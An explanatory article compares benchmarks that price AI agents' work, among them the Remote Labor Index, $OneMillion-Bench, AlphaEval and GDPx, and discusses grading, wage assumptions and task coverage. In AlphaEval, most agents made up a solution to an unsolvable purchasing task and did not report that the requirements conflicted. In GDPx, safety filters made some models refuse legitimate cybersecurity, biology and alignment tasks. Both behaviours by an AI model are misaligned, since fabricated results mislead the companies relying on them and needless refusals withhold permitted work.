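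The Decoder first reported Claude Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. If the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have fallen to 14.6%. The current score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes instead of 35, which suggests that the model completed three of those 22.

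Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the harness. In the first tests, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the July results, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when they needed it. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. Running Claude Opus 4.6 again under these conditions would show how much of the improvement came from the harness.

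The spending limits rose too, from $30 per project in the first tests to $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. At a success rate of 15.8%, an attempt at an average-priced project is worth about $100 to a buyer, before the cost of checking the work. It would be worth only about $45 if the projects the model completed were priced as low as those Manus completed. At a success rate of 41.3%, an attempt at an average-priced project is worth about $261. The first two values are below the $150 limit, but most attempts cost less than the limit, so Claude Fable 5 wouldn't necessarily have lost money. An automation rate is much less useful to a buyer without the average cost of an attempt.

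The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The testers set its threshold so that it matched the human verdicts on four earlier agents, then used it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

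The judge ranked the agents in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how much work they could do. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how a judge can go wrong. The brief asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and look at it from several sides, which agents are still weak at.

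### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and under 2% on freelance projects

In results published within weeks of each other, GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The gap remained as models improved, with GPT-5.5 scoring 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the index.

Length probably explains little of the gap between the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, even though the average freelance project took 28.9 hours and the average GDPval task about seven. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a human, the newer models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. An agent may be unable to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Length may still matter among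 tasks of the same kind, as it does in programming.

File types explain more of the difference. GDPval's deliverables are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance clients wanted videos, 3D models or architectural drawings. Agents struggle to make and check these. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check their work, as when a house's appearance changed from one view to the next. Some agents also had to use a separate video generator, and its faults, including garbled text, carried over into their work. But weak tools can't have been the only problem, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored under 4% after the testers improved the software and extended the time limit.

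The mix of tasks turns this difference in ability into a large difference in scores. Suppose an agent can do 50% of office work and 2% of multimedia work. It would score about 45% on a benchmark that is 90% office work and about 7% on one that is 90% multimedia work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while Mazeika and colleagues removed the writing categories that AI already handled well. Neither mix matches the whole economy, so neither score measures the share of all digital work that GPT-5 could do.

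On GDPval, a flawed deliverable can win if the expert's is worse, whereas in the index an agent's work also has to be good enough for a client to accept. Unlike GDPval's graders, the index's evaluators know which version came from the agent, and their training covers common AI mistakes, which could make them harsher.

OpenAI's graders could measure the effect of grading by judging the freelance deliverables blind, as GDPval does. Some verdicts on deliverables that failed for poor quality would probably change, since those verdicts depend most on taste. The corrupted files and the eight-second video would fail under either standard.

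## Pricing tasks by expert hours: $OneMillion-Bench and AlphaEval

Unlike freelancers, hospital doctors and in-house lawyers earn salaries, so most of their work is never priced individually. A benchmark builder can still estimate its replacement cost by multiplying the hours it takes by an hourly wage. The xbench team had planned to price its own tasks this way, and some of its members later co-wrote a benchmark that does so for every task.

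*$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 tasks in finance, law, healthcare, natural science and industry (including engineering and software). The name refers to the total price of the 200 English tasks, $1,008,370. The 200 Chinese tasks, priced separately, total ¥921,832. According to the dataset card, the healthcare, science and industry tasks are the same in both languages, which leaves 280 different tasks.

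Each task is a written question that calls for a written answer. Unlike in GDPval, the agent receives no files and doesn't have to produce a spreadsheet or slides.

### How an answer earns its price

In one law task, an American supplier sues a Singaporean buyer in Singapore for not paying. Their contract names the courts of Ohio and bars anyone from subjecting the supplier to a foreign court without the supplier's written consent. The buyer argues that the supplier should have given its own written consent before suing. The agent must write as the Singaporean judge and decide whether the case can continue.

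The expert's rubric has 13 criteria worth 50 points and four penalties worth up to 13. For example, the agent gets seven points for correctly defining *forum non conveniens*, the doctrine that lets a court decline a case when another court is better placed to hear it. It loses six for getting the members of the relevant Hague Convention wrong. An LLM judge answers yes or no to each criterion. As in AgentIF-OneDay, the score is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the points available, with a minimum of 0.

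The agent gets credit for the full price of the task if it scores at least 0.7, and nothing otherwise. An answer that earns 38 points scores 0.76 and passes, but the same answer with the mistake about the Hague Convention scores 0.64 and fails. The average law task is priced at $7,666, so that one mistake could remove more than $7,000 from the agent's total.

Penalties are useful because a confident legal error can do more harm than an omission. But the rubrics contain debatable opinions. The Singapore rubric gives five points for inferring, from the fact that the buyer lost its copy of the contract, that the parties hadn't negotiated the clause closely. A company can lose its copy of a contract that it argued over for weeks, so a careful lawyer might refuse to draw this conclusion. A second specialist reviewed every task, and a third stepped in if the first two disagreed, but other specialists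 might still dispute some of the criteria.

### The March 2026 results

Yang and colleagues tested 17 models with and without web search, along with three specialised research agents. These are some of the results with search on the English tasks:

| Agent | Average score | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Value credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.0 | 87 | 43.5% | $483,800 |
| GPT-5.4 High | 59.2 | 76 | 38.0% | $365,500 |
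| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.8 | 57 | 28.5% | $345,300 |
| GPT-5.2 High | 56.9 | 64 | 32.0% | $335,900 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 51.8 | 57 | 28.5% | $330,700 |
| Hunyuan 2.0 Thinking | 30.2 | 6 | 3.0% | $25,600 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since then. The figures for the models tested are also imprecise. With 200 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points.

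Gemini 3 Pro passed seven fewer tasks than GPT-5.2 but scored $9,400 more, because the tasks it passed were worth about $6,060 on average, compared with about $5,250 for GPT-5.2. That difference is only slightly more than the average price of one healthcare task. A buyer would learn more from the results in each field than from this ranking.

Because of the pass mark, an agent's credited value can also move in the opposite direction from its average score. With web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell from 47.9 to 44.6, but its credited value rose from $207,500 to $245,700 because more of its answers reached the pass mark of 0.7.

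Search helped some models and hurt others. Doubao's credited value rose from $123,900 to $330,700, while Kimi K2.5's fell from $203,300 to $162,700. Search results can mislead agents. In one cancer task that required Chinese clinical guidelines, they drew agents towards American or European ones. The choice of search tool also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 did better without search than with the search tool of OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many developers' models.

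Yang and colleagues compare the credited value with the cost of running the agents and conclude that agents with search capture "extremely high profit margins". But nobody paid for the answers, and the comparison leaves out the cost of checking them.

### Where the hours come from

Two or three senior experts estimated how long each task would take, and Yang and colleagues averaged their estimates. Nobody timed a person doing the tasks. The estimates for the English tasks average 25.5 hours, or more than three working days.

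The estimates for all 400 tasks add up to about 9,900 hours, or about 7,100 if each translated task is counted only once. Yet Yang and colleagues report that building the whole benchmark took just over 2,000 expert hours, or about seven for each distinct task. In that time the experts wrote the question, a full reference answer and the rubric, and then reviewed one another's work.

Part of this gap has innocent explanations. An expert who writes a question often knows the answer already, and a reference answer may be rougher than work for a client. But if someone could write a task, answer it and draw up its rubric in seven hours, the task seems unlikely to need 25. If the tasks took seven hours each, the English set would be worth about $280,000. Timing a few experts who hadn't seen the tasks would settle this fairly cheaply.

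### Where the wages come from

Yang and colleagues took American wages from official statistics and, for some highly paid jobs, from industry surveys. The hours hardly differ between fields, but the wages differ a lot:

| Field | Average hours | Hourly rate | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 22.9 | $354.90 | $8,189 |
| Law | 31.4 | $243.00 | $7,666 |
| Finance | 26.1 | $175.70 | $4,593 |
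| Industry | 24.5 | $114.90 | $2,854 |
| Natural science | 22.4 | $84.60 | $1,907 |

One healthcare task therefore counts for more than four science tasks. An agent that passed all the science and industry tasks and no others would have twice the pass rate of one that passed all the healthcare tasks and no others (40% versus 20%), but it would earn less ($190,441 versus $327,557).

The healthcare rate corresponds to about $738,000 a year, which is what a highly paid medical specialist might cost. But the healthcare tasks also cover subjects such as molecular biology, which is also listed under science. At the average price for each field, a molecular biology question would be worth $8,189 as a healthcare task and $1,907 as a science task.

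A task's price depends heavily on the choice of country. The translated Chinese versions of the healthcare tasks have the same estimated hours but an average price of only ¥4,380, or about $640 at the average exchange rate for the first half of 2026. The American price is almost 13 times as high. One healthcare task is worth 1.6 science tasks at Chinese prices and 4.3 at American prices, so an agent that is good at medicine would rank higher at American prices.

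There is also a mistake in the adjustment for benefits such as health insurance and pensions. Where a source gave only wages, Yang and colleagues multiplied them by 1.3 to estimate the full cost to the employer. They based this on US figures showing an average of $33.02 an hour in wages and $15.03 in benefits, or $48.05 altogether. Benefits are 31% of the total, but they are 46% of wages, so the multiplier should be:

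48.05 / 33.02 = 1.46

Correcting this mistake would raise the affected prices by about 12%. If every price came from a source that gave only wages, the correction would bring the value of the English set to about $1.13 million. The mistake matters much less than the doubt about the hours.

### Keeping the tasks that agents failed

Yang and colleagues tried each task on leading agents and kept it only if several failed. They also checked that the hardest tasks were possible. Like the exclusion of writing from the Remote Labor Index, this filtering keeps the benchmark useful for comparing strong agents, but it means the 43.5% pass rate doesn't describe performance on a natural sample of work.

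Yang and colleagues don't report how many tasks they discarded for being too easy, so readers can't calculate from the pass rate what share of professional work an agent can do. Suppose experts in a law firm propose 100 typical tasks, and the benchmark's builder discards 50 because agents can already do them. A new agent that passes 43.5% of the remaining 50 can do about 22 of them. If it can also do the 50 easy ones, it can do about 72% of the original 100. If the builder had discarded only ten, the same pass rate would mean the agent could do about 49%.

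The filter can also distort comparisons between agents. Two equally good agents that fail at different tasks would get very different scores if the builder had used only one of them to choose the tasks. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by using agents from different model families, but an agent that was used to choose the tasks may still be at a disadvantage against one that wasn't.

### What 128 attempts at the same task show

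Researchers describe results over repeated attempts with two measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

In the credit memo example, where the agent had a 75% chance on each attempt, pass@3 was 98% and pass^3 was 42%.

Yang and colleagues measured both on the 40 English finance tasks, with k between 8 and 128. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass@k, but its score levelled off near 30%. This is more worrying than a low score on a single attempt, because it means the agent had almost no chance of solving the other 70% or so of the tasks, and trying again wouldn't help. If it had even a 5% chance on each task, it would have solved nearly all of them at least once in 128 attempts.

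The agents' pass^k fell towards zero as k increased. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle to stay consistent, but requiring 128 successes in a row is too strict a test to show much. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time has only an 8% chance of passing it. The same agent has an 85% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so the results for small values of k are better evidence about reliability.

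### How strict the judge is

Yang and colleagues also had six LLM judges grade the answers of five agents. GPT-5.2 was the strictest and GLM-5 the most lenient. Their scores for Claude Opus 4.6 differed by about eight percentage points, and the gap was smaller for weaker agents. The agents' ranking stayed stable across judges.

A change of judge could still greatly affect the dollar figures. Suppose a lenient judge gives 15 of an agent's answers scores between 0.70 and 0.77. A judge that scored the same answers 0.08 lower would fail all 15, and at the average price of $5,042 the agent's total would fall by about $76,000. The sample code on the dataset card uses GPT-5.4 as the judge, so running it on GPT-5.4's answers would mean the model grades its own work.

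Agreement between language models also doesn't show that they are right, since they may share blind spots. Checking whether a judge is right requires comparing it with human experts, as AlphaEval did.

### AlphaEval's requirements from seven companies

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) draws its 94 tasks from work that seven companies wanted agents to do. The researchers spent about a month with each company, meeting at least once a week. One company that handles clinical trial data first said it needed to convert Word documents into JSON, a format for structured data. The meetings revealed that the agent would also have to identify the phases of a trial, find the rules that trigger each form, match the fields and check the limits.

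Lu and colleagues kept the vagueness of the original requests where they could, because in real work people often leave out what seems obvious to them. The tasks cover six fields:

| Field | Tasks | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 23 | Choose parts from a price list of 2,000 circuit boards | 88.1 |
| Technology research | 11 | Find out what happened to well-funded AI agent start-ups | 76.4 |
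| Software | 11 | Build a mobile app for reading poetry | 71.0 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | Write a report on a start-up's market | 70.4 |
| Healthcare | 16 | Calculate dates for visits in a clinical trial | 50.1 |
| Human resources | 11 | Choose six of 24 applicants for an internship | 38.9 |

Different tasks need different kinds of marking. A program checks whether the chosen circuit boards meet the requirements at the lowest cost, and a browser clicks through the poetry app to see whether it works. When a purchasing problem had no solution, most agents invented one instead of reporting that the requirements conflicted. A company that placed an order based on the invented solution could lose money.

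For the internship, Lu and colleagues compare the agent's choices with the applicants the company actually interviewed, whereas xbench's recruitment test has no such link to real decisions. The agents did poorly, with a best score of only 38.9 across the human resources tasks. If the company interviewed six of the 24 applicants, picking six at random would get 25% right on average. Some of the disagreement may reflect arbitrary choices by the company, since interviewers don't always pick the best applicants.

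### How AlphaEval arrives at $110,000 to $165,000

Lu and colleagues priced the tasks by having an AI system estimate the cost of human work and then asking experts to correct the estimates. The 94 tasks came to 2,420 hours, worth between $154,000 and $231,000 in the United States, or between ¥391,000 and ¥570,000 in China. The estimates depend on multipliers for benefits and assumptions about the spread of wages, which they acknowledge may not hold in every market. A range is better than a single figure such as $1,008,370 because it shows readers that the price is uncertain.

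An agent's value is calculated by multiplying its average score in each of the six fields by the total price of that field's tasks, then adding the results. Suppose there are only two fields, worth $100,000 and $20,000, and an agent scores 80% in the first and 40% in the second. Its average score across the two fields is 60%, but its value is $88,000, or 73% of the total.

The best system was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. It had an average score of 64.4 and a value of $110,000 to $165,000, about 71% of the total. The weakest systems had values of about $70,000 to $105,000.

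AlphaEval gives partial credit, whereas $OneMillion-Bench credits the full price or nothing. Partial credit avoids a sudden jump in value at the pass mark, but a half-correct deliverable is rarely worth half the price. A company can't use a set of clinical trial dates if half of them are wrong, and correcting them may take as long as starting again. An agent that picked interns at random would also get credit for about a quarter of the price.

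The choice between the two rules greatly affects the apparent gap between agents. On $OneMillion-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 received 19 times as much as Hunyuan 2.0 Thinking. With partial credit, it would have received about twice as much, judging by their average scores of 63.0 and 30.2. Neither ratio measures how much more a customer would pay for the better agent.

### What AlphaEval's results say about agent products

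Lu and colleagues tested six models in four commercial products, in 14 combinations. The product made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 in Claude Code but 53.5 in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. GPT-5.2 scored 54.9 in GitHub Copilot but 39.5 in Claude Code. Moving Claude Opus 4.6 from Codex to Claude Code added between $24,000 and $36,000 to its value. Companies need this information to choose an agent, and tests that run every model in the same agent software can't provide it.

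Smaller differences are less certain. Lu and colleagues ran the best system three times and reported a 95% confidence interval of 1.83 points either way. But 1.83 is the standard deviation of the three runs. With so few runs, a proper 95% interval for the average is:

4.30 × 1.83 / √3 = 4.5

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.9 in Cursor and 61.3 in GitHub Copilot, so its lead in Claude Code is within this margin, but its lead over the Codex version exceeds it.

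Claude Opus 4.6 was also the LLM judge for many of the tasks, which could have helped it win. To check the judge, Lu and colleagues had two human experts mark 1,000 rubric points. The judge agreed with the stricter expert on 85.0% of them and with the more lenient one on 89.7%, while the experts agreed with each other on 84.7%. This is good evidence that the judge is about as consistent as a person, though it tends to be lenient.

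It doesn't rule out favouritism, because the judge could agree with the experts overall and still score its own work too highly. The procurement results are more reassuring, since a program marked most of those tasks. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.4 on them and the next-best model scored 66.4, so the judge can't be the only reason for Opus's lead.

### Open prices for office tasks

Outsiders can't recalculate the dollar figures for $OneMillion-Bench. Its dataset card lists seven fields for each task, including the question and the rubric, but no hours, wage or price. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, which researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu released in July 2026, includes a time and a price for each of its 100 tasks, along with the task files and grading code, so anyone who disagrees with a price can change it and see whether the ranking changes.

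The times are also better evidence, because the researchers paid people to do the tasks without AI and recorded how long they took. The average was 2.32 hours and the longest was 8.35. The prices are weaker evidence, because the researchers used the proposer's figure when that person knew what the task would cost, and otherwise combined experts' estimates.

Practitioners proposed 1,715 tasks, and experts cut these to 100 by removing those that were unclear, too easy or too short. All involve documents, spreadsheets, slides or PDFs, and a junior office worker could do them. The best AI model scored 17.9, compared with 27.8 for the people. The test included Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 but none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it doesn't show how the strongest agents would do. The human score also looks low for work that employers would pay for, which suggests that the marking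 is stricter than an employer's standards.

As with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the model with the highest average score wasn't necessarily the one that did best when the researchers weighted the tasks by price. But the prices themselves are tiny. The average task costs $6.86, so all 100 together are worth $686, less than a tenth of one average healthcare task in $OneMillion-Bench. Dividing price by time shows how differently the benchmarks value an hour of work:

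| Benchmark | Average hours per task | Average price per task | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $OneMillion-Bench (English tasks) | 25.5 | $5,042 | $198 |
| AlphaEval | 25.7 | $1,638–$2,457 | $64–$95 |
| GDPval (public tasks) | 6.7 | $361 | $54 |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 | $633 | $22 |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 2.3 | $6.86 | $3 |

Some of this range reflects real differences in pay, since surgeons are paid more than office juniors and American workers more than Chinese ones. But $3 an hour is about ¥20, well below the average rates of ¥119 to ¥313 that Yang and colleagues used for experts in China. The people timed for OmegaUse-OfficeVal may also have been slower than the workers whose prices the experts had in mind.

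These rates affect the headline figures more than the agents' performance does. With the same scores, AlphaEval's best system would be worth about $340,000 at $OneMillion-Bench's hourly rate and about $5,000 at OmegaUse-OfficeVal's.

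## Which work gets tested, and how much of the economy that covers

A benchmark's builders must choose which tasks to test before anyone can price them. GDPval selects occupations with large total wages, while xbench selects work that agents could already do and that someone could score. Four benchmarks from 2026 use other rules and lead to very different conclusions about what agents can do.

### A few tasks from every digital field

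Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam to cover every field whose main work happens on a computer. They argue that AI improves fastest in fields that have a widely used test, as it did in image recognition after researchers released ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They want finance, law and manufacturing to have such tests too, so they aimed for breadth instead of ranking fields by economic size.

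To find the digital fields, Sun and colleagues had a small OpenAI model read each occupation's O*NET record. Only 117 of the 867 occupations in the federal classification remained. The team grouped these into 51 fields and added four newer ones. Practitioners then contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks, of which 323 were still waiting for a final check when the paper came out.

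The agent uses professional software on a virtual computer to do tasks such as laying out a circuit board or calculating legal fees from a billing register. A program marks the result wherever possible, and some mistakes bring the whole score to 0. For example, instructions for a cutting machine get no credit if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished part would have been.

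Automatic marking also affects which work the test can include. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to rebuild an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. They would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because no program could check the result objectively. But a client is more likely to pay for a new game than a copy of an old one.

At launch, the best agent fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9%, or 56 of 122 public tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 53, a gap too small to separate the three agents. The test's breadth also makes its results for single fields very imprecise. Only two of the 122 tasks are in law, so an agent's score in that field must be 0%, 50% or 100%.

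### Three professions in depth

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers far fewer fields in much more detail. It has 480 tasks, with 160 each in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The researchers work at Mercor, which hires experts to produce data for AI developers. They argue that earlier tests of agents were narrow and contrived, and that agents would transform professional services if they could do the work reliably.

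To make the tasks realistic, teams of professionals spent five to ten days on a simulated project, such as planning a wellness company's expansion into new countries. They took roles such as partner and analyst, and one played the client. The agent works with the emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced. The 33 projects average 166 files each.

The agent often has to produce little compared with the size of the project. In 422 of the 480 tasks, it only has to send a message. In one task, it has to work out a company's price-earnings ratio, using a share price from one file and earnings from another. This tests whether the agent can find what it needs in a messy project, but an analyst's boss would usually want the updated financial model as well.

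Vidgen and colleagues also checked the experts' time estimates by asking other experts to do 96 of the tasks. The estimates averaged 1.70 hours and the actual times 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 24% too high. (The paper gives 33%, apparently because it compares the actual times with the average estimate for all 480 tasks.) This is useful evidence about benchmarks that price tasks by expert hours, such as $OneMillion-Bench, where nobody timed the work.

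The top score at launch was 24.0%. By September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on version 1.1, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* later reported 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Better models probably explain most of this rise, but the test changed too. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports new task specifications and tools, and marking that no longer rewards noncommittal answers. The original release also included every request, rubric and expert answer, so developers could have trained on them.

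The test's set-up may matter as well. On Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate version of the test, the top score is 59.1%.

### Fields where SemiAnalysis expects AI revenue

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks choosing work by its share of GDP is a mistake. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models bring high returns. They argue that anyone tracking those models' progress should test them in those sectors.

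GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields: chip design, hardware design, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, quantitative trading, law, software engineering, AI alignment, and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). It excludes government, real estate, and insurance by design.

There is good reason to leave out real estate. Much of that sector's contribution to GDP is rent, which doesn't depend on how well anyone does office work, so its size is a poor guide to how much work agents could do there. But the choice of the 11 fields still depends on a forecast of where AI companies will earn the most. If they end up earning more from routine insurance claims than from chip design, GDPx will have missed the larger market. Revenue also doesn't measure how much work agents can do, and GDPx's fields employ a small part of the workforce.

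In November 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. In finance and law, nearly every model scored exactly 0. Some of the other scores are low because safety filters sometimes stop models from doing tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those three fields. The second ranking is better for judging what the models are capable of, but a security company that wants to buy an agent would need the first, since it can't use a model that refuses the work.

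### Work that people want to hand over

*JobBench* aims to measure whether agents can take over the duties that workers would like to give away. It objects that tests based on economic value treat agents as replacements for people. It uses WorkBank, a survey in which workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like AI to do each duty of their own occupation. The benchmark has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, and half of the tasks are in an easier set.

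The rule leads to different tasks even within the same occupation. Reporters in the survey wanted help checking facts against source material. The JobBench task for reporters includes several years of water-quality data and official guidance, and the agent has to find where pollution exceeded the limits and which communities are at risk. A GDPval task for the same occupation provides the sources in a packet and requires an edited article.

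Economic value still affected the selection, because the builders gave priority to the occupations with the largest total wages among those with an average rating above 3. The selection rule also can't determine what employers do with the time agents save. For example, if an agent takes over a newspaper's fact-checking, the editor can ask for more investigations or employ fewer reporters.

The best published result is 45.9% on the harder set, by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

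### Why the scores can't be ranked

The four benchmarks now have these top scores:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 480 | 82.4% | Tasks that meet every criterion |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 public | 45.9% | Tasks with full marks |
| JobBench | 65 in the harder set | 45.9% | Average share of the marks |
| GDPx | 206 | 12.0% | Average score |

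Agents' Last Exam and JobBench have the same top score, but the scores mean different things because JobBench gives credit for partly finished tasks and the Agents' Last Exam pass rate doesn't. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on Agents' Last Exam rises from 45.9% to 77.4%.

A single model's scores also vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, 43.4% on Agents' Last Exam and 12.0% on GDPx. GDPx tests finance and law too, and models score almost nothing there, so these results don't show that the model can do most of the work in banking and law but little of the work in fields with high AI revenue.

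These differences arise mainly because the builders chose how hard to make the tasks. The experts behind APEX-Agents tried their tasks on leading agents and revised them to be difficult. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to write tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. JobBench's builders instead limited the difficulty, keeping a task only if several agents, over repeated attempts, had together met more than 90% of its rubrics. They would therefore have dropped a task that no agent could do at all, although it might have been ideal for GDPx.

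*Agents' Last Exam* shows how much the choice of tasks affects a score. It divides its public tasks into three levels, and at launch OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 38.1% of the easiest level, 22.7% of the middle level and none of the hardest. Sun and colleagues could have made any of these the headline score by publishing only that level. The set of tasks has also changed since launch. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on an archived leaderboard with 147 tasks and 43.4% on the 122 tasks of version 1.1.

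A model's scores can differ even between two sets of tasks in the same style. Mercor wrote new tasks to extend GDPval, and Claude Opus 5 scored 62.9% on them, compared with 85.6% on the original ones. Mercor's tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on GDPval's public tasks, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

Like $OneMillion-Bench, APEX-Agents may put the agents used to make its tasks difficult at a disadvantage. Its experts revised their tasks against GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all scored about 18% at launch. GPT-5.2 and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which the experts hadn't used, scored 23% and 24%. But GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens (pieces of text) as Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have scored higher because it worked longer.

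### Five per cent of tasks, or three quarters of job families

A separate question is how much of the economy's work appears in any of these tests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to O*NET. A language model read each benchmark task, or prompt, and listed the O*NET tasks it corresponds to. An O*NET task counts as covered if at least five prompts correspond to it. The result depends on what one counts:

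| Unit | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Job families with a covered task | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| Occupations with a covered task | 208 of 923 | 23% |
| Working hours spent on covered tasks | – | about 10% |
| Tasks | 924 of 18,797 | 5% |

All four figures come from the same data, but they differ because one covered task is enough for a whole occupation or job family to count. Suppose a benchmark consists of five requests to draft a contract. It would count as covering the legal job family, one of the seven legal occupations (lawyers), and one of the 22 tasks that O*NET lists for lawyers. The tasks it leaves out include defending clients in court and supervising assistants.

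This also explains a much higher figure for GDPval. DeepLearning.AI's news summary *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports that GDPval covers 47.8% of "work activities". The number comes from the survey by Wang and colleagues, but it is almost certainly the share of job families covered. Their list has 23 families, and 11 of 23 is 47.8%. Their figures for the other benchmarks are also multiples of 1/23.

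Wang and colleagues give the Remote Labor Index a coverage of 21.7%, which is plausible as a share of job families (five of 23) but not as a share of tasks. They list 5,806 O*NET tasks that involve a computer, and they used nine public projects from the index. Those nine projects would have to cover about 1,260 tasks, or 140 each.

GDPval's coverage therefore depends heavily on the unit counted. It includes 11 of 23 job families (48%) and 44 of 923 occupations (5%), and its public set involves 208 of O*NET's 18,797 tasks (about 1%). (These 208 tasks are unrelated to Mercor's 208 occupations.) For the broadest unit, O*NET's 41 general work activities, OpenAI found that GDPval covers 26, and the figures from Wang and colleagues imply 24. That difference is much smaller than the differences between units, and because the two teams sorted the tasks separately, their agreement suggests that the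 method is fairly reliable.

Agents' Last Exam instead measures coverage by field, using its own list of 55. Sun and colleagues report that GDPval covers 16 of these fields, the Remote Labor Index 14, and Agents' Last Exam all 55, which is unsurprising because they drew up the list for that benchmark. The list also leaves out a lot of computer work, since it comes mainly from 117 occupations, while Wang and colleagues found some computer work in 743.

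Working hours are the best of these units for a claim about how much work agents can do, because they give more weight to tasks that take up more of people's time. Mercor's 10% is still a rough estimate, since it relies on a language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task. It probably also understates coverage, because Mercor left out benchmarks that models had mastered, limited the number in each job family, and included only 29 in total.

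The figures are also low partly because much work is physical. If all 924 covered tasks are among the 5,806 that involve a computer, the tests cover about 16% of computer tasks, compared with 5% of all tasks.

Within computer work, Mercor found that tasks exposed to AI are more likely to appear in a benchmark if they belong to an occupation with a large wage bill. Lawyers' tasks are well covered, for example, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks hardly appear. Wang and colleagues found a larger gap in management. They classify 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of benchmark examples involve management. Both studies suggest that benchmark builders have concentrated on some kinds of office work and neglected others that agents might do equally well.

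### Work that almost nobody tests

Benchmarks leave out some work because it is hard to test. For example, a benchmark usually tests only the memo that a credit analyst writes about a bakery's loan. The analyst also phones the owner to ask why flour costs doubled. She remembers that the owner's last two forecasts were too optimistic, though she never wrote this down. She may visit the bakery and see that the ovens are old. Two years later, she finds out whether the bakery repaid the loan.

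Her other work involves conversation, unwritten knowledge, physical presence and results that take a long time to appear. Some benchmarks test parts of this, for example with simulated colleagues, but Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks barely test interaction with others, which is part of most jobs. In APEX-Agents, an expert played the client while the teams built the projects, but the agent gets a single request and has no client to talk to.

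These omissions matter because agents are likely to do better on the work in benchmarks than on the work outside them, so results from a few tasks may not apply to the whole job. The work that is easiest to test is also the easiest to train on, because a developer can use the same automatic checks to reward a model for success. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that progress speeds up once a field has a good test. The gap between tested and untested work may grow as developers train on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

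A survey by Vidgen and colleagues suggests how much work this leaves out. The 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers who responded said they spent only 47% of their time on core activities such as analysis and drafting. The rest was meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time.

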